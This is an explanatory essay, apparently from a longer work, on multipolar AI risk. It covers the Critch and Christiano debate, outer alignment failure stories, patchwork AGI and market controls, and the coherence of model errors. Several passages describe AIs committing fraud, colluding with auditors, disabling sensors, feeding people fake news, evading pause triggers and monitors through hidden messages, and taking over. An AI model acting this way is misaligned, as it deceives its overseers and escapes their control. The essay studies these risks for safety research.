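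Christiano argued that the firms maximise production, which shareholders don't want for its own sake. They want money for houses, security or their children. A firm that served them would also automate all its work, trade with other automated firms and produce as cheaply as it could, but Christiano couldn't see why the proceeds would stop reaching them. He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain to its board where the economy was heading. Once food and oxygen ran short, he argued, it should work as hard to secure them as other machines worked to build factories.

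Another commenter doubted that companies try to benefit their shareholders even now, arguing that they try to raise the share price instead. They might do that by poisoning the town where some shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor whose shares the same people own. An AI that served such a company faithfully could harm the company's owners. This is a fair point about what firms tell their AIs to do, but shareholders who were about to suffocate could change the instructions if the AIs still obeyed them.

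Critch answered with a story about check-ins. At first, the automated chief executive meets its board regularly, and the directors correct it when it has misunderstood what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less closely, but the directors tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Critch added that firms find it easier to agree on simple aims, such as producing more, than on complicated ones, such as protecting human values. The shareholders lose out because their own directors approved each small loss of control.

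Christiano still considered this AI misaligned, because it keeps its owners happy from day to day while moving further and further from what they really want. If someone takes your belongings and won't give them back when you ask, the fact that you could have prevented it by checking on him every day doesn't excuse him. Christiano thinks this is the sort of behaviour alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

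Critch's answer works well for the middle of his story, where a board might knowingly accept slightly worse decisions in return for speed, and the AI would be right to obey. It works badly for the end, because directors who cancel the weekly meeting haven't asked the AI not to warn them that they're running out of air, and a one-line warning would hardly slow the company down.

One commenter suggested that Christiano and Critch disagree about how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and rules that gave every firm time for check-ins might keep it safe. If a check-in takes a large share of the effort spent training the AI, it is badly misaligned. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as AI improves, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive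 firm.

Someone else asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't arrange a slowdown, since many of them would see the danger and could propose one to their boards. Critch worried that the parts of each country devoted to production would become better at making deals with one another than the countries were. Christiano asked for an example. He saw no reason for manufacturers to cooperate more readily than their governments, because an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would lose out to one that sold it. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. But two firms that served their shareholders would have the same reason to make that deal, so it doesn't explain why the shareholders end up with nothing.

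### Alignment by degrees

Critch thought Christiano was treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks. Critch prefers to treat it as a quantity that researchers can increase, and warns against rounding a number very close to 1 up to 1. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is almost zero.

Christiano was happy to talk about degrees of alignment, but said it made no difference to his objection. The AIs in the production web know of something they could do that would be much better for their owners, and they don't do it, so he would give them a very low score on any scale.

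Critch's arithmetic is correct, but errors multiply like this only when each step starts from the result of the one before and nobody corrects the losses, as in Alexander's chain of a hundred companies between a mine and the nearest human. If a million AIs instead work separately for a million owners, and each wastes 0.01 per cent of what it manages, the total waste is still 0.01 per cent. If people fully restore the original aim after every thousand steps of a chain, alignment never falls below about 90 per cent, however long the chain is. This supports Critch's concern about check-ins, since a board that abandons them removes the corrections.

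Small risks also compound if a single failure would be fatal. Suppose each of a million AIs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the world, and these chances are independent. The chance of surviving all of them is again about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if the AIs are copies of one model, and are either all safe or all unsafe, the chance of disaster could be just 1 in 10,000. Real AIs would probably fall between these two cases.

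Critch acknowledged that there might be a "basin" around perfect alignment, so that an AI that started close enough would correct its remaining faults, much as Flint's ball rolls back to the bottom of the bowl. But Critch doubted that the basin was very wide, and thought its width might depend on how the AI's owners were bargaining with other people.

Nearly aligned AIs could also do great harm without a long chain of errors. One commenter imagined two AIs that give 90 per cent weight to human values and 10 per cent to controlling resources. They compete ruthlessly because neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, and their competition makes the Earth uninhabitable.

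An invented example with more AIs makes it easier to see how this might happen. A habitable Earth is worth 100 points to people, and each of 1,000 AIs can build more factories. Building gives an AI 1 point of resources and takes 0.1 points from people. Each AI's score is 0.9 times people's points plus 0.1 times its own resource points, so it builds, because building adds 0.1 to its score and subtracts only 0.09. When all the AIs have built, the Earth is worth nothing to people, and each AI's score has fallen from 90 to 0.1.

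This is negative-sum competition, and all the AIs would be far better off with a binding agreement not to build. Kosoy thought aligned AIs might work out how to cooperate, or design successors that could, although she wanted more research on it. Critch thinks people need to develop bargaining methods first. The commenter who proposed the example also doubted that it would apply to every design. An AI that chose its strategy by predicting what people would approve of wouldn't compete this way, because people wouldn't approve. Researchers can partly test this by putting well-behaved agents in groups.

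### Governments with honest advisers

Shulman argued that even if companies couldn't make a deal, governments could impose one. By his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the world economy and a larger share of the AI and computing industries. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

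Suppose each government had AI advisers that didn't lie to it. They would warn its leaders that uncontrolled competition was likely to kill everyone, including the leaders. They could also help the government stop an AI company, or its products, from overthrowing it. Internationally, only a handful of governments would have to agree, and they could give up a lot of growth and still stay ahead of smaller countries. Shulman therefore expects them to behave more as they have with nuclear weapons than as they have with climate change, where much of the benefit of acting goes to other people.

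In Critch's story with adaptable banks, countries with loose rules undercut the stricter ones. Shulman argued that the great powers could force the looser countries to stop. He allowed that this might fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could prevent it. He also accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

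Critch asked him for a probability and gave his own. He put the chance at 10 per cent or more that, this century, two or more cultures would keep giving up control over their technology until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover at about 3 per cent at most. Three years earlier he would have given much higher figures for both, but he had lowered them because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. These are one researcher's judgements, but if a race between several powers is more than three times as likely to kill everyone as a single power taking over, it makes sense that he gives priority to studying how the powers interact.

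Another commenter offered a counterexample in which the flash war happens with mostly aligned AIs. Two governments hand military decisions to AIs that they wrongly believe are excellent strategists. The AIs commit themselves to immediate retaliation, tell their governments about it and sincerely recommend it as the best policy. Then something triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene, even though everyone was trying to do the right thing for their own side.

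Shulman found it implausible that leaders would hand over control so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He argued that an AI capable of running a nuclear war should also be able to estimate the risk of starting one, and that an honest AI would tell its government about that risk. The commenter replied that leaders might trust an AI's military judgement because it had done well in other fields, and that overconfident military bureaucracies have misled governments before. Once the fighting had started, leaders might also be afraid to take back control.

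The counterexample works because one-to-one alignment is about what an AI is trying to do, and an AI that tries to give honest advice can still be wrong, particularly about a war unlike any before it. The counterexample limits Shulman's argument but does not overturn it, because leaders who knew their AIs were untested could keep them away from the weapons.

Shulman's argument is also strongest when the danger would kill the leaders themselves. In gradual disempowerment, a government might lose its reasons to listen to citizens while its leaders remained comfortable. In a later discussion, one commenter imagined a citizen asking an aligned AI for help. The AI agrees that people are losing influence and that the government needs massive reform. But overseers loyal to the government are watching the AI, so it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government and offers mental health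 advice instead.

### When training is to blame

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano described two ways humans could lose control of the future to many AI systems rather than a single one. In one, people train AIs on whatever they can measure, such as reported crime, and the measurements improve while the things people care about get worse. In the other, training happens to produce AIs that seek influence. They behave well while doing so gains them more, until a shock leads many of them to fail or rebel at once.

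Christiano told a longer story in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* in 2021, after Critch's post reminded him that he had a similar one. In this story, AIs run factories, invest money, design weapons and build other AIs. People soon can't follow what the AIs are doing, so they judge them by results. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives two reasons why people could lose track in this way. The AIs would be numerous, fast and expert in their fields. Also, people who put an AI to work today often have to understand the job well, but AI may take over the task of putting AIs to work.

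Judging AIs by results goes wrong almost immediately. A financial AI puts its customers' money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as reports from the city still look good. People respond by adding cameras and auditors, and by penalising an AI when someone later discovers a fraud.

The financial AI shows why such penalties aren't enough. In a hypothetical case, a customer invests 100,000 dollars, and training rewards the AI based on the profit on the customer's statement. The trainers then change the reward to account for any fraud discovered within five years.

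| What the AI does | Original reward | Reward after the change | Customer's real gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invests honestly | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Joins a fraud that collapses within five years | 20,000 | −100,000 | −100,000 |
| Joins a fraud that nobody discovers | 20,000 | 20,000 | −100,000 |

The change makes the clumsy fraud unattractive, but the undetectable one still earns more than honest investment. Better monitoring removes more of the frauds that people can detect, and makes the AI more trustworthy as long as it can't find a fraud they would miss. But a more capable AI has more ways to deceive its monitors. In Christiano's story, the AIs eventually take over the cameras, disable the sensors and replace the training data with perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

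Competition matters in this story too. A country could shut down its new factories while experts worked out what the factories were doing, but if it did so alone, it would become militarily irrelevant. In a comment, Christiano still attributed the catastrophe to how the machines were trained. Each machine was trying to make things look good to people in hindsight, and together they succeeded. The Catastrophe did not come from machines that were trying to help people but failed because of how they interacted. If researchers had known how to train AIs that cared about the customer's real gain, the same economy could have grown just as fast without the catastrophe.

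Christiano didn't present this as a forecast. In his story, alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently and the outcome is worse than he expected. He also thought it fairly unlikely that AIs would keep caring about appearances in exactly the way their training rewarded. If they developed other goals and behaved well only to gain power, he expected the failure to come sooner.

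### What each side concedes

Rohin Shah compared the two stories in his newsletter. He thought each needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and would no longer be very plausible if people fixed either one. Critch agreed, including that better alignment would help. He accepted the word "misaligned" for the firms in his story, though he would have said "imperfectly aligned".

Critch's disagreement with Christiano is partly about where an additional researcher would do the most good. Critch expects technology companies to pay for work on making AI do what they want, so he would rather have newcomers study how AIs and institutions can cooperate. Christiano answered that few people were working on alignment at the time and that a field is hard to expand quickly. He also thought customers would be reasonably happy with an AI that only appeared to do a good job, so the profit motive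 might not make AI safe enough. The fraudulent financial AI is an example, since its customers would recommend it to their friends.

Christiano conceded that an aligned AI wouldn't automatically be good at bargaining, and that AI could threaten humanity in ways other than misalignment. He also said the people in his 2021 story could have saved themselves by making deals in advance or building better institutions. Shulman thought reasonably good one-to-one alignment would remove most of the risk, but named competitive pressure as the main reason anyone would give a badly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

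Kosoy's concession may matter most in practice. Aligned AIs might have to compete with unaligned ones that are already in use, so making an AI safe must not make it less capable. She suspected this was impossible in the strictest sense, and that aligned AIs would need a significant head start. They would get one only if somebody held the others back, which requires the kind of agreement Critch wants people to work on. Christiano thinks aligned AIs would be at only a small disadvantage if alignment turned out to be easy, and calculates that rivals whose only advantage was saving more of their income would gain ground very slowly.

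### Christiano's warning in 2026

In November 2026, Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the host, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, also spoke grimly about the alignment problem and the little time left to solve it.

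Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He puts the risk over three years near 50 per cent if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*). In 2021 he told AXRP that the possibility of failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. That was an estimate of lost value over the whole future, so it can't be compared with the newer figures to show how much more likely he now thinks a takeover is.

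In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks Christiano about the technical prospects for aligning AIs. Christiano thinks that fixing known ways of cheating and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AIs will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving one another.

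He also wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still developing, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Cheating and poor graders are problems with how people train each AI, but on this account rivalry could leave people too little time to fix them.

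Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. A single AI could take over in this sense, and so could thousands of AIs from rival companies. Critch's 2021 estimate of 3 per cent was only for a takeover by one power, so Christiano could think a takeover much more likely without disagreeing with that estimate.

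## When a group of systems counts as one optimiser

A group of systems can itself be an optimiser. If thousands of AIs from rival companies took control of the world, they could therefore be both thousands of optimisers and one. A group can even push steadily towards an outcome that none of its members want. But a group of very capable members can also fail to push towards any outcome, so we can't tell from the members' abilities whether the group will behave like one machine with a goal.

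### General intelligence in pieces

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which superintelligent AI takes the form of many services, a model Drexler calls "comprehensive AI services". One service translates languages, another designs machines, and others develop new services. Together they could eventually do almost any task, including AI research, although none of them needs plans for the world.

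Drexler thinks it is a mistake to assume that a collection of AI services must act as a single agent. A translation service, for example, finishes its task when it returns the translated text. It has no later results to protect, so it has no reason to resist shutdown or gather resources. He uses the orthogonality thesis to support this view, since it implies that a highly intelligent system can have a small goal that it finishes in a second. The translation service doesn't have to improve itself either, because other services are responsible for developing it.

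John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising some number. Drexler points out that a system can meet these conditions trivially. For example, a system that acts only once can't contradict itself. He also notes that customers of several services can ask one to criticise a plan another has proposed, which they couldn't do if the services were one agent.

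He thinks agent-like behaviour could emerge from AI services without anyone intending it, just as evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler creatures. He also expects harmful interactions between services to be routine. His description of services as narrow components is less accurate now, because companies build many different services on the same few general-purpose models, and these can negotiate. But he is still right that a collection of services can do nearly everything without having a single goal.

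In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo considers groups of artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are AIs that can do any task people routinely do. Ngo expects that anyone who trained one AGI would make many copies of it to get more work done, and would let the copies share what they learned. He calls the result a collective AGI and compares it to humanity as chimpanzees might see it. No single human was clever enough to take over the world, but millions of humans built on one another's knowledge until the group could.

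Ngo thinks a collective would probably be less goal-directed than a single AGI of equal ability, because its members may have different goals. But competition between members could push the group towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. A collective might also be harder to correct, because when members share a reward, it is difficult to work out which member's actions earned it. An agent that starts to learn a new skill may get in the others' way at first, so the reward falls and the agent learns to stop practising it.

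However, people might be able to read the messages the members exchange. Ngo suggests limiting how much members can send, but a commenter warns that AIs would respond by compressing their messages until they looked like random noise.

The same commenter doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and several, and proposed a test in which every cable between two sets of computers is cut. If both sides carry on optimising, there were two optimisers. By this test, a chess program that keeps the board on one computer and its search on another is a single optimiser, because neither half can play alone. Two trading firms are clearly separate. Many real systems would fall in between, since each half might carry on but do its job badly.

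In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI might first appear as a patchwork of narrower agents. In their example, an agent that has to write a financial report asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends. It then combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. They expect such networks to spread because the best general model is too expensive for most jobs, and because shared communication standards make it easy for one agent to find and hire another.

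They think a patchwork could grow slowly as agents gain skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing up the work. It might go unnoticed at first. To detect one, they would look for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. A network that includes people, perhaps doing narrow physical jobs, would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the objectives.

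These are mostly signs of general ability. A network could show all of them while doing only what its customers asked, so we also need to know whether it has an aim of its own.

### A road network that optimises

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make everyone's journey slower. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers divide evenly between the two routes, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

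Someone then opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in 20 + 20.01 = 40.01 minutes. Others follow her until all 4,000 are on the narrow roads, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody can save time by switching back to one narrow road and one wide one, because that would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

None of the drivers wanted this, but their choices minimise a quantity now called a potential, which the economist Robert Rosenthal identified in 1973. If drivers joined each road one at a time, and we recorded how long the road took as each driver joined, the potential would be the sum of these times across all the roads.

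Before the shortcut opens, each narrow road has 2,000 drivers and contributes (1 + 2 + … + 2,000)/100 = 20,010. Each wide road contributes 2,000 × 45 = 90,000. There are two of each, so the potential is 40,020 + 180,000 = 220,020. After the shortcut opens, each narrow road has 4,000 drivers and contributes (1 + 2 + … + 4,000)/100 = 80,020. The wide roads and the shortcut contribute nothing, so the potential falls to 160,040.

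| | Before the shortcut | After the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers on each narrow road | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Drivers on each wide road | 2,000 | 0 |
| Minutes per trip | 65 | 80 |
| Total minutes of driving | 260,000 | 320,000 |
| Rosenthal's potential | 220,020 | 160,040 |

Whenever one driver changes route, the potential changes by exactly as much as her own travel time. The first driver to take the shortcut leaves a wide road that takes 45 minutes and becomes the 2,001st driver on a narrow one that takes 20.01. Her trip gets 24.99 minutes shorter, so the potential falls by 24.99. She also delays each of the 2,000 drivers already on that road by 0.01 minutes, or 20 minutes in all, but she ignores this delay and the potential doesn't include it. Drivers switch only to shorten their own trips, so every switch lowers the potential. Since there are only so many ways to arrange the drivers,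 the switching must eventually stop.

The drivers are an optimising system in Flint's sense. The target is the state in which everyone takes the shortcut, and the drivers reach it from any starting arrangement because a narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes and a wide one always takes 45. None of the drivers has to know that the potential exists. If the police sent 1,000 drivers back to the old routes, those drivers would return to the shortcut as soon as the police left. Other drivers in the same hurry would do the same, so the process is also agent-agnostic.

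If every driver had an AI navigator that did exactly what its owner wanted, the trips would still take 80 minutes, and better navigators would only produce this result sooner. The navigators might propose that everyone avoid the shortcut, but a driver who broke the agreement would get home in 40 minutes instead of 65, so someone would have to enforce it. This is a small example of what Critch worries about. It also fits Christiano's concession that aligned AIs wouldn't automatically be good at bargaining.

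If a single driver were persuaded to give up the shortcut, her trip would take five minutes longer and the other drivers would barely benefit. Changing the roads works much better. A toll worth 25 minutes of a driver's time would empty the shortcut. After Stuttgart invested in its roads in 1969, traffic didn't improve until the city closed a newly built section. In the example, though, a planner could make the shortcut useful by sending just 500 drivers along it. The average trip would then take about 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the shortcut opened.

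Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a similar case among AIs in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. Three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and other programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. The restaurants end up fully booked but with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although each system has done its job. Testing one of these systems against a fixed record of past bookings wouldn't reveal the problem, because it comes from how the other systems respond.

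Trivedi and colleagues add that a group usually has several stable outcomes, some much better than others, and that small early differences can determine which one it reaches. The road network is a special case because it has only one stable outcome and every driver adds the same delay. In some networks where lorries add more delay than cars, no arrangement is stable and drivers can keep switching routes forever. We therefore can't assume that an economy, which is far less regular than a road network, is minimising or maximising some number.

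### Consistent members without a consistent goal

A group can also lack a goal even when each of its members has a clear one. Suppose three AI agents run a company and vote on how to spend its surplus.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | Robots | Land | Batteries |
| Agent 2 | Land | Batteries | Robots |
| Agent 3 | Batteries | Robots | Land |

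Agents 1 and 3 prefer robots to land, agents 1 and 2 prefer land to batteries, and agents 2 and 3 prefer batteries to robots. Whatever the company chooses, two of its three agents would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

If the company has decided on robots and each change of plan costs 1,000 dollars, a majority will vote to pay for a change to batteries. Another majority will then vote to change to land, and a third to change back to robots. The company ends up with its original plan and 3,000 dollars less. A paperclip maximiser would never do this, because it ranks all its options by a single number.

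We can't get any such number for the group from the votes, and adding up the members' own numbers doesn't solve the problem. As Drexler says, there is "no canonical way to aggregate utilities over agents". If we doubled all of Agent 1's numbers, they would still describe the same preferences, but Agent 1 would count for twice as much in the total.

This makes the argument for instrumental convergence harder to apply to groups, since it assumes an agent with a final goal. But the group could still do harm. All three agents would vote for a larger surplus, because each hopes to win the next vote on how to spend it. The company could therefore gather resources consistently even if its decisions about how to use them keep conflicting.

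Someone who controls the order of the votes could also supply the missing goal. To get robots, she has the agents vote on land against batteries, then on the winner, land, against robots. To get batteries, she starts with robots against land. She doesn't need a vote herself, so if one of the company's AIs schedules the meetings, it may influence the outcome more than the three that vote.

### What would make a network an agent

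In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for counting a group as an agent. The group itself must have representations of how things are and motivations about how they should be, and be able to act on both.

The drivers don't meet the conditions for counting as one optimiser, because they have no shared picture of the traffic and no shared aim. The three company agents come closer to meeting them, but their votes can't determine the company's preferences.

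Groups can have the same trouble with beliefs. Suppose the three agents consider a plot of land and agree that the company should buy it if and only if the price is fair and the site is dry. Agent 1 thinks both are true. Agent 2 thinks the price is fair but the site is wet. Agent 3 thinks the site is dry but the price is too high. By two votes to one, the group concludes that the price is fair, that the site is dry, and that it shouldn't buy, which is inconsistent with the rule all three agents accept.

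The group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the price and the site, and accepting whatever conclusion follows from those votes. It then buys the land, although two of its three members would have refused. The group therefore has a view of its own, in the sense that nobody could discover it by asking each member whether to buy. List and Pettit think a group must keep its attitudes consistent in some such way to act as an agent, and that its attitudes may then differ from its members'.

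*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares organisations of this kind with AI systems, since both can be non-human agents with goals. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to networks of AIs. Some networks might become group agents, as companies do. Others might stay more like a financial market, where prices combine what thousands of traders know without anyone forming an overall view. Such a market can still do things no trader could do alone.

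On List and Pettit's account, a network of agents would itself become an agent only if it had something like a shared record of what it treats as true, a way to settle conflicts between aims, and enough control over its members to act on the result. Adding more agents wouldn't be enough. The agent that organises the financial report already provides a simple version of all three, but only until the report is finished. If it kept its own records, chose its own next project and replaced members that refused to help, the network would look much more like a single agent.

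Whether the network counts as one optimiser affects how hard it would be to stop. If the city closes the shortcut, the drivers may complain, but they go back to their old routes, and there is no coordinated effort to get the shortcut reopened. A company that made money from the shortcut might hire a lawyer to challenge the closure.

Critch avoids calling his processes agents because he thinks it would add confusion, but in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* he offers an informal definition for readers who want to use the word. A process running on a group of agents could itself count as an agent if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them.

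Traffic arguably passes, because it involves only part of each driver's life and adding or removing one driver barely changes it. But someone told that traffic is an agent might expect it to foresee a road closure and try to prevent it. Critch's caution therefore seems sensible, and people can look for the control loops behind a process without first deciding whether it has a mind or a goal.

### Merging by bargain

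AIs with different goals might also become one agent on purpose. Suppose a paperclip machine and a staple machine are competing for the same 100 tonnes of steel. A war would destroy 40 tonnes and leave 60 for the winner. The paperclip machine has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so its expected gain is 48 tonnes and the staple machine's is 12.

One well-known way to choose among deals that leave both machines better off than war, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is to pick the one with the largest product of the two gains. Here that means splitting the 40 tonnes saved by avoiding war equally, so the paperclip machine gets 68 tonnes and the staple machine gets 32.

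The systems could build a new machine to carry out the deal and then hand everything over to it. A paperclip maximiser would agree to this, even though instrumental convergence predicts that it will protect its goal, because it judges the new machine by how many paperclips will exist. 68 tonnes of steel make more paperclips than 48.

The joint goal would need careful wording. If a tonne of steel makes equal numbers of paperclips and staples, a machine that maximised the total but weighted paperclips slightly more would make no staples. The new machine could instead divide the steel in fixed shares, or maximise the product of the gains.

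Such a merger would make a multipolar world unipolar without a war. People who had hoped to play the two machines off against each other would face only one, and would have had no share in the deal unless they had been able to help or harm one of the machines.

The machines might not merge if they disagreed about who would win a war. If each thought it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, each would expect 54 tonnes from a war, and no deal could give both that much. They would also have to check that the new machine had the agreed goal. Davidson's point about rival countries applies here, because a machine that opened its code for inspection might reveal its secrets.

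A third machine can make a bargain less stable. Suppose any two of three machines could overpower the other. If two of them agree to take 50 tonnes each, the third can offer one of them 60 and keep 40 for itself. The machine now left out can offer 50 tonnes to the one with 40, and so on. As with the company's votes, some majority would always prefer a different deal. The machines would need some way to bind themselves to a deal before the next offer arrived.

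Drexler thinks engineers can easily prevent AIs from colluding. A program that always gives the same output for the same input can't negotiate or adjust its behaviour to suit another agent's purpose, which is a good reason to build systems from such programs where possible. This approach doesn't help much with an agent whose owner wants it to negotiate, since the same skills would let it reach other agreements.

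Copies of one model might not need to bargain at all. Tomašev and colleagues note that a group of copies may have fewer conflicts than a group of people. That depends on the copies' goals. If their goal is for the world to have more paperclips, it doesn't matter which copy makes them. But if each copy's goal is to serve a different company, the copies may conflict as much as the companies do.

### Markets as a form of control

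Tomašev and colleagues propose controlling networks of agents mainly through the markets in which the agents trade. They would put these markets in a sandbox, a closed environment where people check what goes in and out. Before joining, an agent would have to pass safety tests. It would also need a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, so that someone is answerable for what it does.

The market would record each agent's actions in a ledger that nobody could secretly alter. Investigators could then trace a harmful result back through a long chain of agents. An agent with a good record would get access to more work, and one that broke the rules could lose its credentials. Each agent would have to deposit a bond before taking on a risky job, and would lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or carelessly.

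They would also tax harm to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with near-copies of existing entries would pay a high fee, like the toll on the shortcut, because it made searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. Other rules would slow the market after a sudden burst of activity, or stop agents that run code from directly contacting agents that hold data. That might make it harder for a tight cluster of agents to grow into something more powerful.

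Tomašev and colleagues think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can see the transactions between agents more easily than what goes on inside a single agent. This is plausible for a market of separate agents, but less so if the agents have learned to hide their real dealings in ordinary-looking messages, as the commenter on Ngo's essay feared.

The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. A market is useful only if it can affect the outside world, but every connection that allows this could also let something dangerous escape. Agents could overwhelm the people who check their work. They might also learn to stay just below the level of activity that triggers a pause, so the researchers would keep some of the triggers secret. Safety checks cost time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers paid extra for certified agents.

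The size of bond needed to deter cheating depends on how often the overseer catches it. Suppose an agent can make 10,000 dollars by cheating, and keeps the money even if caught. If the overseer catches one cheat in four, a bond of more than 40,000 dollars makes cheating unprofitable. If the overseer begins to collude with the agents and catches only one in a hundred, the bond would have to exceed a million dollars. Bonds would therefore be weakest as a control if the network, including its overseers, had begun to act as one agent. Tomašev and colleagues similarly warn that a patchwork AGI might capture the market's central infrastructure and disable its safeguards or use them as weapons.

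*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) discusses the patchwork hypothesis and points out that checking that each agent is safe does not show that the whole system is. It proposes monitoring for AGI-level abilities in the network as well as in individual agents. Australia's industry department paid for a report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute on the risks of multi-agent systems and how to control them.

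These controls will do little if the agents trade elsewhere. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent markets by whether someone designed them and by how easily things pass between them and the human economy. If nobody designs the market and nothing separates it from the human economy, the agents are taking part in the economy people already have. The paper treats this as the default. A company that moved its agents into a sandbox would accept delays and fees that its rivals avoided, so most companies would probably wait until a government required all of them to do it.

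## Whether today's AI systems pursue fixed goals

The paperclip and staple machines could make a deal because each had a fixed goal and judged every offer by it. Today's AI systems may pursue goals much less consistently. If the single-agent view is right, they should become more consistent as they become more capable. Experiments and incidents from 2025 and 2026 provide a partial test of this prediction.

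The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that the paperclip story assumes a superintelligent machine will be "supercoherent", meaning it pursues one goal without wavering. But he calls humans, apparently the cleverest animals on Earth, a "hot mess" of habits and aims that undermine one another. An AI could therefore do harm by working steadily towards the wrong goal, or by acting in ways that serve no goal.

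### Consistent and random errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and others, measures how consistent a model's errors are by giving it the same task many times. The study counts errors that keep recurring in the same way as bias and errors that differ between attempts as variance.

Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

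Suppose a coding agent attempts the same repair many times, and four automatic tests check each attempt. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The error is the average squared distance between the agent's scores and a perfect 1 on every test.

| Agent | How it fails | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Always fails the fourth test | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
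| B | Fails one test each time, at random | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 75% |
| C | Fails each test one time in ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

Agent B passes each test three times in four, so its average score is 0.75, which is 0.25 below perfect. Its bias² is therefore 0.0625 (0.25²), and the rest of its error is variance. Agent C makes the fewest mistakes but has the highest error-incoherence, because error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not how much error there is.

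Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and answered questions about how an AI should behave, for example, if someone wanted to disconnect it. For most tasks, the researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

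The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, and their errors were more random. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion open. One reason for doubt is that when the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so confusion may cause long reasoning rather than result from it.

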